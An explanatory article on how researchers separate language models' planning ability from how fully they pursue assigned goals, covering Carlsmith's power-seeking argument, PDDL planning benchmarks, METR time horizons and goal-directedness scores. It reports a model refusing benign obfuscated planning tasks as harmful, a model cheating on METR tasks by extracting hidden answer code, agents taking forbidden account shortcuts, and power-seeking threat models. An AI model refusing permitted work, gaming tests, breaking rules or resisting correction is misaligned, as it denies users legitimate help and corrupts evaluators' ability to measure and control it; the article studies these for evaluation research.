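# How well language models plan, and how fully they pursue the goals they are given

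## Two quantities inside the phrase "planning in pursuit of goals"

Large language models are neural networks that learn from very large bodies of text to predict how a text continues. Developers then train them further to follow instructions, and increasingly run them as agents, which carry out tasks of many steps on a computer. Two properties affect how useful and how dangerous these models may become. The first is planning ability, which is whether a model can find a sequence of actions that leads to a goal. The second is how fully a model uses this and its other abilities to pursue the goal that a user gives it. Researchers measure the two with different experiments, but people arguing about the risks of advanced AI often refer to both at once as "planning in pursuit of goals".

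### Carlsmith's definition of agentic planning

Joseph Carlsmith set out a widely cited argument of this kind in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), while at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He calls the property agentic planning. A system has it if it "makes and executes plans, in pursuit of objectives", and does so "on the basis of models of the world". The familiar shorthand, "planning in pursuit of goals", includes the planning and the objectives but omits the execution and the world models.

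Carlsmith's standard example is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes the trip. A machine meets his definition if an observer can predict its behaviour by supposing that it picks actions for their outcomes, whatever happens inside it. Its objectives need not be long-term, or the same in all circumstances. MuZero, a program that learns a model of a board game and uses the model to plan its moves, qualifies, but a thermostat doesn't.

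Two of his clarifications matter for language models. A system that writes out a plan, such as a model completing a prompt for an excellent business plan, does not count as an agentic planner unless it chooses its output to promote its objectives. A system can also become an agentic planner when someone gives it a task, even if it had no objective before.

The central step of Carlsmith's argument depends on agentic planning. He supposes that by 2070 people will be able to build systems that plan in this way, outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, and understand what power would do for them, and that people will have strong incentives to build them. His Instrumental Convergence hypothesis is that such a system, if its objective is flawed, will by default try to gain and keep money, computing power and continued operation, because these help with almost any objective. From there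 he argues that humans could permanently lose control. His example of a flawed objective without power-seeking is a power-grid controller that, in certain storms, wrongly supplies only one of two towns. The failure may do a lot of harm, but it does not threaten humanity's whole future as long as the controller does not hack into more computers or resist correction. For a flawed objective to lead to power-seeking, a system must both be able to plan a route to power and use that ability in pursuit of its objective. Carlsmith warns that people may use a weak notion of agentic planning at one point in the reasoning and a strong one at another.

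*When Should We Worry About AI Power-Seeking?*, a later essay by Carlsmith (February 2025), separates these conditions. One is the ability to search over plans and execute one. Another is that planning must actually drive the system's behaviour in the case at hand. The ability does not guarantee this, since a language model may produce a decent business plan without choosing its words for their consequences. The system must also be coherent enough over time to execute the plan it chose instead of dropping it for other priorities. People often fail this condition, for example by resolving to go to the gym every day and then not going. Carlsmith puts what the system is trying to bring about, and over how long a period, under a separate heading, motivation.

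### Capabilities and propensities

This split reflects a general distinction in AI testing between capabilities and propensities. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) informally defines a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. Systems can combine the two in many different ways. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the European Union's Code of Practice for AI also requires developers to examine propensities as a source of risk beyond capabilities.

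Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, gave the distinction a mathematical form. They start from a standard model in educational testing, which puts the chance of success on a test item at σ(a(θ − b)). Here θ is the ability of whoever takes the test, b is the item's difficulty, a is how sharply the item separates strong from weak candidates, and σ is an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. For a propensity they multiply a rising curve by a falling one, so that apart from a scaling factor the chance of success is

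σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ)).

Now θ is the strength of the tendency, and success on an item is likely only when θ lies between that item's lower limit l and upper limit u. If u goes to infinity, the tendency can no longer be too strong, and the model reduces to the ordinary capability model.

One of their examples is a system that likes red and must pick the pot with more money in it. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue pot $101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice. If the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference does. The system may be equally good at counting money in both cases. Its tendency to favor red causes the failure, and how strong that tendency must be to cause it depends on the situation.

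Planning competence is a model's ability to reliably produce a valid plan when asked for one. A planning task consists of a formally specified starting situation, a goal and a set of allowed actions. A valid plan is a sequence of those actions that leads from the start to the goal, so a computer program can check whether a proposed plan works. Benchmarks of planning competence measure this skill, which Carlsmith says is not enough by itself for agentic planning.

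A model's assigned goal is the one in its instructions. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a model's "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". They object that earlier AI research often equated goal-directedness with task performance, which arguably reflects capability more. Their score compares what a model achieves with what it would achieve if it used its abilities fully.

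They apply it to language-model agents. Such an agent is a language model run in a loop. A program gives the model instructions and a description of the situation, the model reasons in writing and names an action, and the program executes the action and reports the new situation. A reasoning model is a language model trained, largely by reinforcement learning (rewarding outputs that score well), to work through a problem at length before it answers. It can also run as an agent. This training could plausibly improve a model's planning or its readiness to keep working on a problem, and a higher score alone would not show which had changed.

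### Four models and one set of blocks

One of Everitt and colleagues' tasks illustrates this separation. The agent learns the heights of a few blocks and must divide them into two towers as close in height as possible. The score is the height of the lower tower. To measure what a model can do, the experimenters repeatedly ask whether it can think of another arrangement, and they separately test how well it evaluates arrangements and picks the best.

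Five blocks of 9, 8, 7, 6 and 5 centimetres can be divided into two towers in fifteen ways. In the best division, the 9 and the 8 form a tower of 17 centimetres and the other three blocks form one of 18. Picking a division at random gives a lower tower of 11.7 centimetres on average. Of four hypothetical models, two can come up with all fifteen divisions and two with only three, whose lower towers measure 11, 12 and 14 centimetres. The goal-directedness score in the last column is the share of the possible gain over random play that each model achieves.

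| Imaginary model | Best lower tower within its ability | Lower tower it builds | Goal-directedness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good planner that stops early | 17 cm | 14 cm | 0.44 |
| Poor planner that does its best | 14 cm | 14 cm | 1 |
| Strong in both | 17 cm | 17 cm | 1 |
| Weak in both | 14 cm | 12 cm | 0.14 |

An evaluator who saw only the towers could not tell the good planner that stops early from the poor planner that does its best. Both build 14 centimetres, so the evaluator would rate both as mediocre planners. But a firmer instruction might get the good planner to 17 centimetres, while the poor one is already building as high as it can. A low task score is therefore a bad guide to what a model could do if it tried harder.

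The score of the model that is strong in both planning and goal pursuit is the easiest to interpret, because a random guess finds the best division only one time in fifteen. The model that is weak in both builds a tower barely better than a random guess would produce. Its evaluator would probably blame the planning, train the model to plan better, and then find that it still submits an early guess.

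Early stopping does happen. Everitt and colleagues reproduce a run in which Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro had to build two equal towers from blocks whose heights it could learn only through noisy measurements. It wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it measured each one only once and built a poor pair of towers.

However, if a model does not realise that a second arrangement might beat its first, stopping there is a planning mistake and only weak evidence about its effort. Everitt and colleagues had to add a hint to the prompt before all their models reliably understood that a first guess might not be the best. The boundary between competence and propensity therefore depends partly on how explicit the instructions are.

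### What "pursuing a goal" can mean

The last column of the table measures one sense of pursuit, the full use of one's abilities, over a single short task. Staying with a goal over time is different. Carlsmith's gym-goer may train very hard on Monday and never return. Similarly, an agent could work at full effort on its assignment for an hour and then turn to a side issue. A short test would favour that agent over one that kept to its assignment for weeks at half effort.

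People also speak of pursuing a goal when they mean breaking a rule to achieve it. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tests for this with simulated office work. In one task, the agent must submit a computing job before a deadline. It may use its own account and request a higher quota or priority, but it could also submit the job through another account with more privileges. Where the policy forbids this, using the other account is a rule-breaking shortcut, meaning an action that helps complete the task but violates the instructions or a policy. The scoring software records completion and shortcuts separately, because an agent can complete the task without the shortcut, or take the shortcut and still not complete the task.

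Breaking a rule to reach a goal does not always mean that an agent is pursuing the goal harder. Borrowing an account may be less work than filing a request and waiting for the answer, so the agent that borrows one might be making less effort. Everitt and colleagues lean towards linking rule-breaking with strong pursuit when they call excessive goal-directedness a prerequisite for unethical means to a longer-term goal. But their score can't measure such excess. It reaches 1 when a model makes full use of its abilities, and a value above 1 would mean that the experimenters had misjudged those abilities. A user who states a goal and a rule has asked for both, so an agent that stops rather than break the rule has not fallen short, any more than an employee who makes money for the firm but declines to commit fraud.

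An agent could do all of these things without having a goal of its own, meaning one that it acquired in training and would pursue whether or not anyone assigned it. Everitt and colleagues test only how fully a model pursues the goal in the prompt. They point out that developers may also have trained the model to keep its answers short and finish promptly, and that these aims can conflict with stacking blocks precisely. A model that measures each block only once may therefore score low on the assigned goal because it is pursuing brevity.

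The opposite error is also possible. Carlsmith describes an AI system trained to find the exit of a maze, where a green arrow marks the exit in every training maze. The system may learn to look for the arrow instead. It will seem to be pursuing the exit until it is put in a maze where the arrow is somewhere else.

Behavioural tests have this problem because of how they are designed. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes the usual method, in which the experimenter compares an agent's actions with the best possible ones for a candidate goal. A close match shows that the candidate fits the behaviour in that setting, but other goals may fit it equally well. Researchers also still disagree about when it is right to attribute goals to language models at all. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues are cautious on this point, and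 their label for a shortcut describes the action without specifying its cause.

Carlsmith's argument can apply to either kind of goal. The system may have picked up the flawed objective in training, as with the arrow, or received it through instructions that leave out something people care about. An experiment that assigns a goal and measures how fully the model pursues it is directly relevant to flawed instructions, but much less relevant to objectives picked up in training.

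## Planning benchmarks with machine-checked plans

How well a model plans is easier to measure than how fully it pursues a goal, because a computer program can check whether a plan works. Computer scientists worked on automated planning for decades before large language models existed, and they developed a formal language for stating tasks, programs that solve the tasks, and programs that check the solutions. Many tests of planning in language models reuse these tools.

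### Stating a task in PDDL

The formal language is the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which describes a planning task in two files. The domain file lists the types of objects, the possible relations between them and the available actions. The task file names the particular objects, the facts that are true at the start and the facts that must be true at the end. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) gives the example of delivery by truck. Its domain file states that a truck can drive between two connected cities, and a task file might place a truck in Paris with a package that must end up in London.

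Each action has preconditions, which are the facts that must hold before anyone can take it, and effects, which are the facts that it makes true or false. Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022), in *PlanBench*, explain the format with Blocksworld, a domain in which a hand moves blocks around on a table, one at a time. In PDDL, the action of putting a block down looks like this:

```
(:action put-down
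  :parameters (?ob)
  :precondition (holding ?ob)
  :effect (and (on-table ?ob) (clear ?ob) (arm-empty)
               (not (holding ?ob))))
```

Here ?ob stands for any block. The hand can put down only a block it is holding. Afterwards the block is on the table and clear (nothing is on top of it), and the hand is empty.

Let s be the set of facts that are true at some moment. An action a has preconditions pre(a), adds the facts add(a) and deletes the facts del(a). It is possible in s only if s contains all of pre(a), and the new set of facts is then

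s′ = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a).

A fact stays true unless an action deletes it. A plan is valid if each action is possible when its turn comes and the final set of facts contains the whole goal. A validator is a program that checks a plan by working through it one action at a time. Researchers commonly use one called VAL.

Checking a plan takes one pass through its steps, but finding a plan can be very hard. As Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) note in *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, classical planning is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the problem's size. No known method is fast in every case.

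### A valid and an invalid plan for three blocks

Suppose that block C is on block A, and that A and B are on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The hand can pick a clear block up from the table, put it down, stack it on another clear block, or unstack it from the block below. This plan is valid:

| Step | Action | What must hold before it | What holds after it |
|---|---|---|---|
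| 1 | Unstack C from A | C is on A, C is clear, the hand is empty | The hand holds C, A is clear |
| 2 | Put C down | The hand holds C | C is on the table and clear, the hand is empty |
| 3 | Pick up B | B is on the table, B is clear, the hand is empty | The hand holds B |
| 4 | Stack B on C | The hand holds B, C is clear | B is on C, B is clear, the hand is empty |
| 5 | Pick up A | A is on the table, A is clear, the hand is empty | The hand holds A |
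| 6 | Stack A on B | The hand holds A, B is clear | A is on B, the hand is empty |

A planner that handles the two parts of the goal in the order they appear also starts by moving C to the table. It then picks up A, stacks it on B, and tries to pick up B to stack it on C. The validator rejects this plan at step 5 because A is on top of B, so B is not clear. If the planner had stopped after step 4, each of its actions would have been possible, but the validator would still have rejected the plan because B is not on C.

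A valid plan can also include unnecessary steps. Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues describe a plan by OpenAI's GPT-4 for a task with four coloured blocks, where the goal was to have the orange block on the red one. The red block could have stayed where it was, on top of the blue one, but GPT-4 moved it to the table first and so took six steps instead of four. The validator accepts this plan, although a test that requires the shortest plan would reject it.

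### PlanBench and the first reasoning models

Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University developed PlanBench in 2022. At that time, most claims that language models could plan were based on everyday tasks, in which a model may just remember how people usually do things. Each of PlanBench's prompts, about 26,250 in total, begins with the permitted actions and their conditions. Programs generate the tasks and check the answers. Models must write plans and also do other tasks, such as judging whether a given plan works, recognising a reworded goal, and replanning after an unexpected change.

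The group has kept testing new models on the same 600 Blocksworld tasks, which have three to five blocks and take 2 to 16 steps. Progress was slow for two years. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) found that the best ordinary language model they tested, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of the tasks. GPT-4 solved about 35%.

Even these scores may overstate how well the models planned, because the internet has a lot of text about stacking blocks. The group therefore also used obfuscated tasks, in which the meaningful names are replaced so that only the formal structure remains. A classical planner, a program that searches systematically for a sequence of actions, does equally well on both versions, but every ordinary language model solved fewer than 5% of the same 600 tasks when misleading words replaced the names. The models may simply not have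 recognized what the words stood for, but GPT-4 still solved only 10% when the experimenters put the translation into the prompt.

Gemini 1.5 Pro has no score on the obfuscated tasks because it refused to answer, and gave the reason that a response would be harmful. The refusal is not evidence of how well it could have planned, since even a benchmark of pure planning measures competence only if the model attempts the tasks.

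In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model. It solved 97.8% of the 600 block-stacking tasks with ordinary names and 52.8% with misleading ones. In case the misleading words had leaked into the model's training data, Valmeekam and colleagues also made a version with random strings. o1-preview solved 37.3% of those tasks, while earlier models solved none. Their longer study found a similar drop in a delivery domain called Logistics, where o1-preview solved 94% of 200 tasks with ordinary names and 52% with random ones.

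o1-preview did much worse on larger tasks. It solved only 23.63% of 110 Blocksworld tasks with 6 to 20 blocks, whose shortest plans take 20 to 40 steps, and most of the tasks it solved needed fewer than 28 steps. These tasks used the ordinary names, so the length of the plans was probably the main obstacle. This early version also appeared to have a limit on how much it could reason about each task, which may have lowered its score.

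Valmeekam and colleagues also altered 100 of the small tasks so that no plan could reach the goal. o1-preview correctly called 27% of them impossible, gave an empty answer for 19%, and gave a complete but wrong plan for the other 54%. With random names, it recognised only 16% as impossible and wrongly called 11.5% of the solvable tasks impossible. They mention network security as a practical use for this skill, since an analyst may want to establish that no plan of attack exists.

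The o1-preview model was expensive for what it did, costing $42.12 per hundred tasks compared with $1.80 for GPT-4. Fast Downward, a free classical planner, solved all 600 tasks on a personal computer in about a quarter of a second each, while o1-preview took 40 seconds on average.

### Harder tasks from the 2023 planning competition

o1-preview scored 97.8% on the small Blocksworld set, so the set could no longer separate good models from better ones. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp instead used eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, in which researchers enter classical planners. They generated 45 new tasks in each domain, with the same range of sizes as in the competition, so that no model could have seen the solutions in training. The largest Blocksworld task has 477 blocks. Their first results date from 2025, and a 2026 version adds newer models.

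Each language model received the two PDDL files, one solved example from each of two other domains, and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt per task and could not use tools, so it could not write and run a search program. VAL checked the answers. The three classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 gibibytes of memory per task. LAMA is a common baseline, and DecStar and Scorpion Maidu won two of the competition's tracks in 2023. The measure is coverage, the number of the 360 tasks for which a solver finds a valid plan.

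| Solver | Coverage, ordinary names | Coverage, random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (classical) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (classical) | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Coverage by OpenAI's models rose from 20 to 205 in four months, between the April 2025 version of GPT-4.1 and the August 2025 version of GPT-5. Corrêa and colleagues think the likely cause is GPT-5's training on problems that require reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro is the newest model they tested, and Google has since released Gemini 4, so 245 probably understates what current models can do.

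The lead of eleven tasks over Scorpion Maidu depends on the choice of domains.

| Domain | Best of the three classical planners | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, random names | Steps in LAMA's longest plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (rebuild towers of blocks) | 29 | 34 | 31 | 1,194 |
| Childsnack (serve sandwiches, respecting allergies) | 31 | 44 | 40 | 252 |
| Floortile (robots paint a floor pattern) | 21 | 25 | 18 | 62 |
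| Miconic (an elevator delivers passengers) | 45 | 36 | 35 | 1,438 |
| Rovers (planetary vehicles collect samples) | 34 | 16 | 15 | 1,194 |
| Sokoban (push boxes onto marked squares) | 22 | 15 | 14 | 860 |
| Spanner (collect spanners and tighten nuts) | 38 | 45 | 44 | 21 |
| Transport (deliver packages by vehicle) | 33 | 30 | 34 | 212 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro is far ahead in Childsnack and Spanner, where the same short pattern of actions recurs many times. Without those two domains, Gemini would have solved 156 tasks and Scorpion Maidu 181. Someone who knew in advance which of the three classical planners suits each domain could have solved 253 tasks, more than Gemini did.

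Gemini is furthest behind in Rovers, Miconic and Sokoban, which are three of the four domains with the longest plans. The classical planners solve every task in Miconic. Moving passengers with an elevator takes little ingenuity, but a large task takes over a thousand steps, and a single impossible action makes the plan invalid. Length can't be the only obstacle, because Gemini beats all three planners in Blocksworld, where plans are just as long. Its written reasoning shows that it often moves every block to the table and then builds the goal towers, a simple method that produces a valid plan for any Blocksworld task if the model keeps track of the blocks. GPT-5 once produced a valid Miconic plan of 1,729 steps.

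### What the obfuscated tasks show

A model that relies on familiar words should fail when the names are random, as GPT-4.1 did. Coverage fell much less for the later models, by 40.8% for DeepSeek-R1, 25.9% for GPT-5 and 5.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But Gemini reasoned at greater length when the names were random, sometimes up to its limit of 65,536 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), so familiar names had reduced the amount of reasoning it needed.

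However, a model may still recognize a disguised domain. Corrêa and colleagues could read Gemini's reasoning, and found that the model often identified the domain from the structure of the actions alone. It consistently identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, where it may have been drawing on solutions and strategies from its training data. It never identified Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner.

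Gemini's coverage fell by seven tasks in both groups of domains, from 141 to 134 in the four it did not recognise and from 104 to 97 in the four it did. If its success depended mainly on recognition, it should have lost more tasks in the first group. The equal losses are fairly good evidence against the idea that the model only recalls known puzzles, although eight domains are few and some of the differences must be chance. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved four more Transport tasks with random names than with ordinary ones, and there is no obvious reason why random names should help.

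### How much of "LLMs can't plan" survives

Kambhampati and colleagues, the best-known critics of the idea that language models plan, argued in a 2024 position paper that such models can't plan by themselves but can help other programs do so. In their view, an ordinary language model performs approximate retrieval, producing text that resembles what it has read without working out what each action would change. Their main evidence was the collapse in performance on obfuscated tasks, because changing the names would not affect a system that worked through the preconditions and effects.

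The newer scores overturn the practical part of this claim. Current models produce valid plans by themselves on tasks much larger than those the critics used, and the best models do so nearly as often when the names are random. Whether the scores also refute the theory about retrieval depends on what counts as a language model. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati already treated o1 as a different kind of system, a "large reasoning model" that does approximate reasoning instead of approximate retrieval. On that reading, the critics were right about GPT-4, and their theory doesn't cover reasoning models. Corrêa and colleagues treat GPT-3.5 and GPT-5 as stages in the same line of progress and conclude that the question of whether language models can plan "is settling". The label matters little for questions of risk, since AI companies now sell reasoning models and run them as agents.

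The critics are still right that language models lack the guarantees of classical planners. A classical planner returns only valid plans, and many of them will find a plan whenever one exists, given enough time and memory. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on almost a third of the tasks, and without a validator a user could not easily tell its good plans from its bad ones. Kambhampati's group recommends a loop in which the model proposes a plan, a validator checks it for errors, and the model tries again until the plan passes. Ordinary language models in such a loop reached 82% on part of the small Blocksworld set. The loop outputs only plans that are valid under the PDDL description, so if the description leaves out a locked door, the validator will approve a plan that goes through it.

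Language models also remain less efficient than classical planners. The planners run on a single processor core and often finish within seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gibibytes of graphics-processor memory. Corrêa and colleagues estimate that language models use orders of magnitude more energy and time than the planners. This difference matters more for choosing a tool to schedule deliveries than for assessing what an AI system can do.

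The third surviving objection concerns optimal planning, which requires the shortest or cheapest plan. Corrêa and colleagues accept any valid plan, and they write that classical planners keep a decisive advantage when only the best one will do. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, complicate this. They work at Google DeepMind and gave Gemini 3 Pro Blocksworld tasks in which the shortest possible plan has a known length. In most of their tasks, the blocks that must form the goal tower start out in separate towers. Removing a block that is in the way takes two actions, and so does adding a block to the goal tower. If k blocks must go into the tower and the i-th of them has dᵢ blocks on top of it, the shortest plan has

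2(d₁ + … + dₖ) + 2(k − 1)

actions. For two blocks with three and one blocks on top of them, this gives 8 + 2 = 10.

Gemini found shortest plans for some tasks with more than 100 goal blocks. LAMA, which does not aim for the shortest plan, began to fail or to produce ever longer plans at about 25 goal blocks. A second classical planner, which guarantees the shortest plan if it finishes, solved none of the tasks. However, the experimenters gave both planners only 60 seconds, compared with 30 minutes in Corrêa and colleagues' test. The tasks also favor a solver that spots the pattern, because clearing each goal block and then stacking the blocks in order is always optimal and requires no search.

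When the experimenters put two goal blocks in each tower, which breaks the pattern, Gemini still found a valid plan for about 58% of the tasks, but an optimal one for only 10%. Its plans were typically 25 to 35% longer than necessary. Even on the simpler version, it solved only 21% of the tasks optimally, with roughly the same rate of valid plans. These results are hard to reconcile with Bohnet and colleagues' description of a model that either finds the optimum or fails completely. The safest reading is that Gemini can apply an optimal method to very large tasks when it knows one, but cannot reliably find the shortest plan in general.

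### What a valid plan leaves out

In classical planning, the planner knows every relevant fact and every possible action from the start, and each action does exactly what its description states, so it only has to work out the plan. This is seldom true for an agent that books a trip or repairs a program. It must find out which flights exist or where the error is, and may have to act before it knows. Conditions also change while it works, and it must notice when they do. PlanBench includes a test of replanning, but the change is stated in the prompt.

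Nobody carries out the plans in these benchmarks. A model that writes 1,000 correct elevator moves has shown that it can keep track of a long sequence in its reasoning, but not that it would make the same moves one by one in a real building, check that each had worked and continue after a fault. Carlsmith treats execution as a separate part of agentic planning for this reason. The model is also given a precise goal and a list of permitted actions, so it doesn't have to work these out from a vague request.

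The benchmarks also reveal little about goal pursuit, because a single answer ends the task and the model has no competing instructions and no rule it could gain by breaking. This is mostly an advantage, since it helps keep other tendencies out of the score. Some still affect it, though. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused some tasks, and a model that stopped reasoning early would also look like a worse planner than it is. Coverage therefore measures how many tasks a model solved when asked, and it may be able to solve more.

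### Time horizons on long tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tests them on tasks closer to real work. Its agents get a computer and a task, mostly in software, and must find information, write and run programs, and correct their own mistakes. To compare tasks of different sizes, METR times skilled people on them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time these people typically need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The horizon measures how long people take, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in ten minutes.

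The calculation resembles the capability curve from educational testing, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty of a task. If people need time t, the model's chance of success is

σ(β(log H − log t)),

where H is the time horizon and β is how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the chance is one half.

In November 2026 METR added tasks that take people far longer than the original ones and tasks that are more open-ended. It found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review. In METR's own report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) note that the capabilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder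 to measure.

A tenfold increase in the time a task takes people does not always mean the same increase in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, but rose almost steadily outside that range. Extending a time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

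Models also do less well where success is a matter of judgment. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of the results useful. It adds that newer models have risen from clearly below METR's standard to borderline above it within a year. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares estimated METR horizons with data from inside two AI companies. At a success rate of 80%, the estimates are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found for its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. He criticizes extrapolation from METR's chart. The comparison suggests that a horizon on well-defined tasks is a poor guide to the horizon on messier ones, but it does not show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly.

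A time horizon doesn't separate planning from goal pursuit. Completing a task that takes a person 20 hours requires a workable plan, the skill to carry it out and the persistence to finish. As with the block towers, a low score may come from poor planning or from stopping early, and a longer horizon may reflect progress in either.

Cheating distorts the score further. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. When METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent program. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others its intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. METR reported that its time horizon estimate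 depended heavily on how it detected and treated such attempts.

Suppose, for example, that a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take people ten hours. It solves four honestly, cheats in three and fails three. If the evaluators count cheating as success, the model succeeds 70% of the time and its horizon appears longer than ten hours. If they count it as failure, the rate is 40% and the horizon appears shorter. If they drop the three attempts that involved cheating, the rate is 57%, but the model may have cheated on the tasks it found hardest.

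None of the three figures measures how often the model could have succeeded without cheating. A model may cheat because it cannot solve the task, or it may take a shortcut on a task it could have solved properly. METR believes the wording of its prompts can influence how often models cheat, so a new prompt could change a model's time horizon even if its ability to plan stayed the same.

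## Experiments on how fully models use their abilities

To tell poor planning from early stopping, an evaluator needs an estimate of how well a model would have done if it had used all its abilities. In the spring of 2025, Everitt and colleagues made such estimates for eight language models. They tested each model on the separate parts of a task, used the results to estimate how well it could do the whole task, and compared that estimate with its actual performance.

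### The goal-directedness score

Each task has a return, a number that is higher the better the model does, such as the height of a tower. Let R be the model's average return, R₀ the average return from random actions, and R* the best average return that the model's own abilities allow. The goal-directedness score is

(R − R₀) / (R* − R₀).

Random play scores 0, full use of the model's abilities scores 1, and a model that does worse than chance gets a negative score.

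R comes from observing the model, and R₀ is easy to calculate. R* is harder to determine, because nobody can be sure they have seen a model at its best. To estimate it, Everitt and colleagues use tasks made up of separate subtasks. They measure the model's errors on each subtask in isolation, then simulate an agent that makes the same errors but otherwise does everything right.

The simplest task is to build the tallest tower from two blocks, chosen from a set of three, four or five. The blocks are between 5 and 10 centimetres high. The model doesn't know their heights, but it can measure each block any number of times. Each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height, and the prompt explains that readings are noisy and that repeating them helps. Averaging n readings of a block of height h leaves a typical error of 0.1h/√n, which for an 8-centimetre block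 is 0.8 centimetres after one reading and 0.4 after four. With five blocks, the average gap between one block and the next tallest is about 0.8 centimetres, so a model that measures each block once will quite often choose the wrong pair.

The subtask is to estimate the height of a single block. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Flash took readings of 8.90, 10.47 and 8.41 centimetres and submitted their average, 9.26. The true height was 9.46, so the error was 0.20 centimetres. Many such runs give a representative sample of the model's errors.

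The simulation then repeats these steps 10,000 times:

1. Pick one of the model's actual runs of the tower task, and note the true heights of the blocks and the height of the tower that the model built.
2. For each block, draw an error at random from the model's height-estimation runs and add it to the true height.
3. Choose the two blocks with the largest estimated heights.
4. Record the true height of the tower that these two blocks make.
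5. Record the height of a tower made from two random blocks.

The average tower height is R* for step 4, R₀ for step 5, and R for the model's own towers.

Here is an invented example. Its estimation errors are larger than 10% noise would normally cause, which keeps the numbers simple. Suppose that the blocks are always 9, 8 and 6 centimetres high. The three possible towers are 17, 15 and 14 centimetres high, so random choice gives 15.33 on average. In one simulated run the errors are −0.1, −1.2 and +0.9, and the estimates are therefore 8.9, 6.8 and 6.9. The imaginary agent wrongly picks the 9 and the 6 and gets a tower of 15 centimetres. If it makes this mistake in 10% of runs and builds the 17-centimetre tower in the rest, R* is 16.8. The model itself builds the 17-centimetre tower in only 60% of its runs and the 15-centimetre one in the other 40%, an average of 16.2. Its score is

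(16.2 − 15.33) / (16.8 − 15.33) = 0.59.

The same model would score only 0.52 if it were compared with perfect play, which would produce a 17-centimetre tower every time. This score is lower because it also counts mistakes that the model would have made even with its most careful measuring. A second model that builds equally good towers but is worse at measuring, with an R* of 16.2, would also score 0.52 against perfect play, but its goal-directedness score would be 1.

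### Earlier measures that do not remove competence

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, including Everitt, 2024) proposed a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness, which does not make this allowance. The measure builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that it is reasonable to attribute a goal to a system when doing so helps to predict what the system does.

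The calculation starts from a candidate goal, stated as a utility U for each outcome. For every level of success at that goal, it finds the most random behaviour that would achieve that level, so that the prediction assumes as little as possible. When there is a single decision, this behaviour picks action a with a probability proportional to exp(β × U(a)). At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the best action becomes certain. The measure uses the β that best predicts the system's actual behaviour, and compares this prediction with one that treats all n actions as equally likely:

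average of log(predicted probability of the action taken) − log(1/n).

Their example is a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right and moves one way or the other. Utility is +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. Suppose it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best β is log 2, which predicts exactly this rate, and the average log probability is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. For random movement it is log 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse therefore scores 0.19, while a mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum.

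Two mice could both reach the cheese 80% of the time for different reasons. One always heads for the cheese but is clumsy and turns the wrong way one time in five. The other never makes a wrong turn but loses interest one time in five. Both get 0.19, but Everitt and colleagues' score would separate them. The clumsy mouse scores 1 because it achieves everything it can. The distracted mouse could reach the cheese every time, and random movement would reach it half the time, so it scores (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

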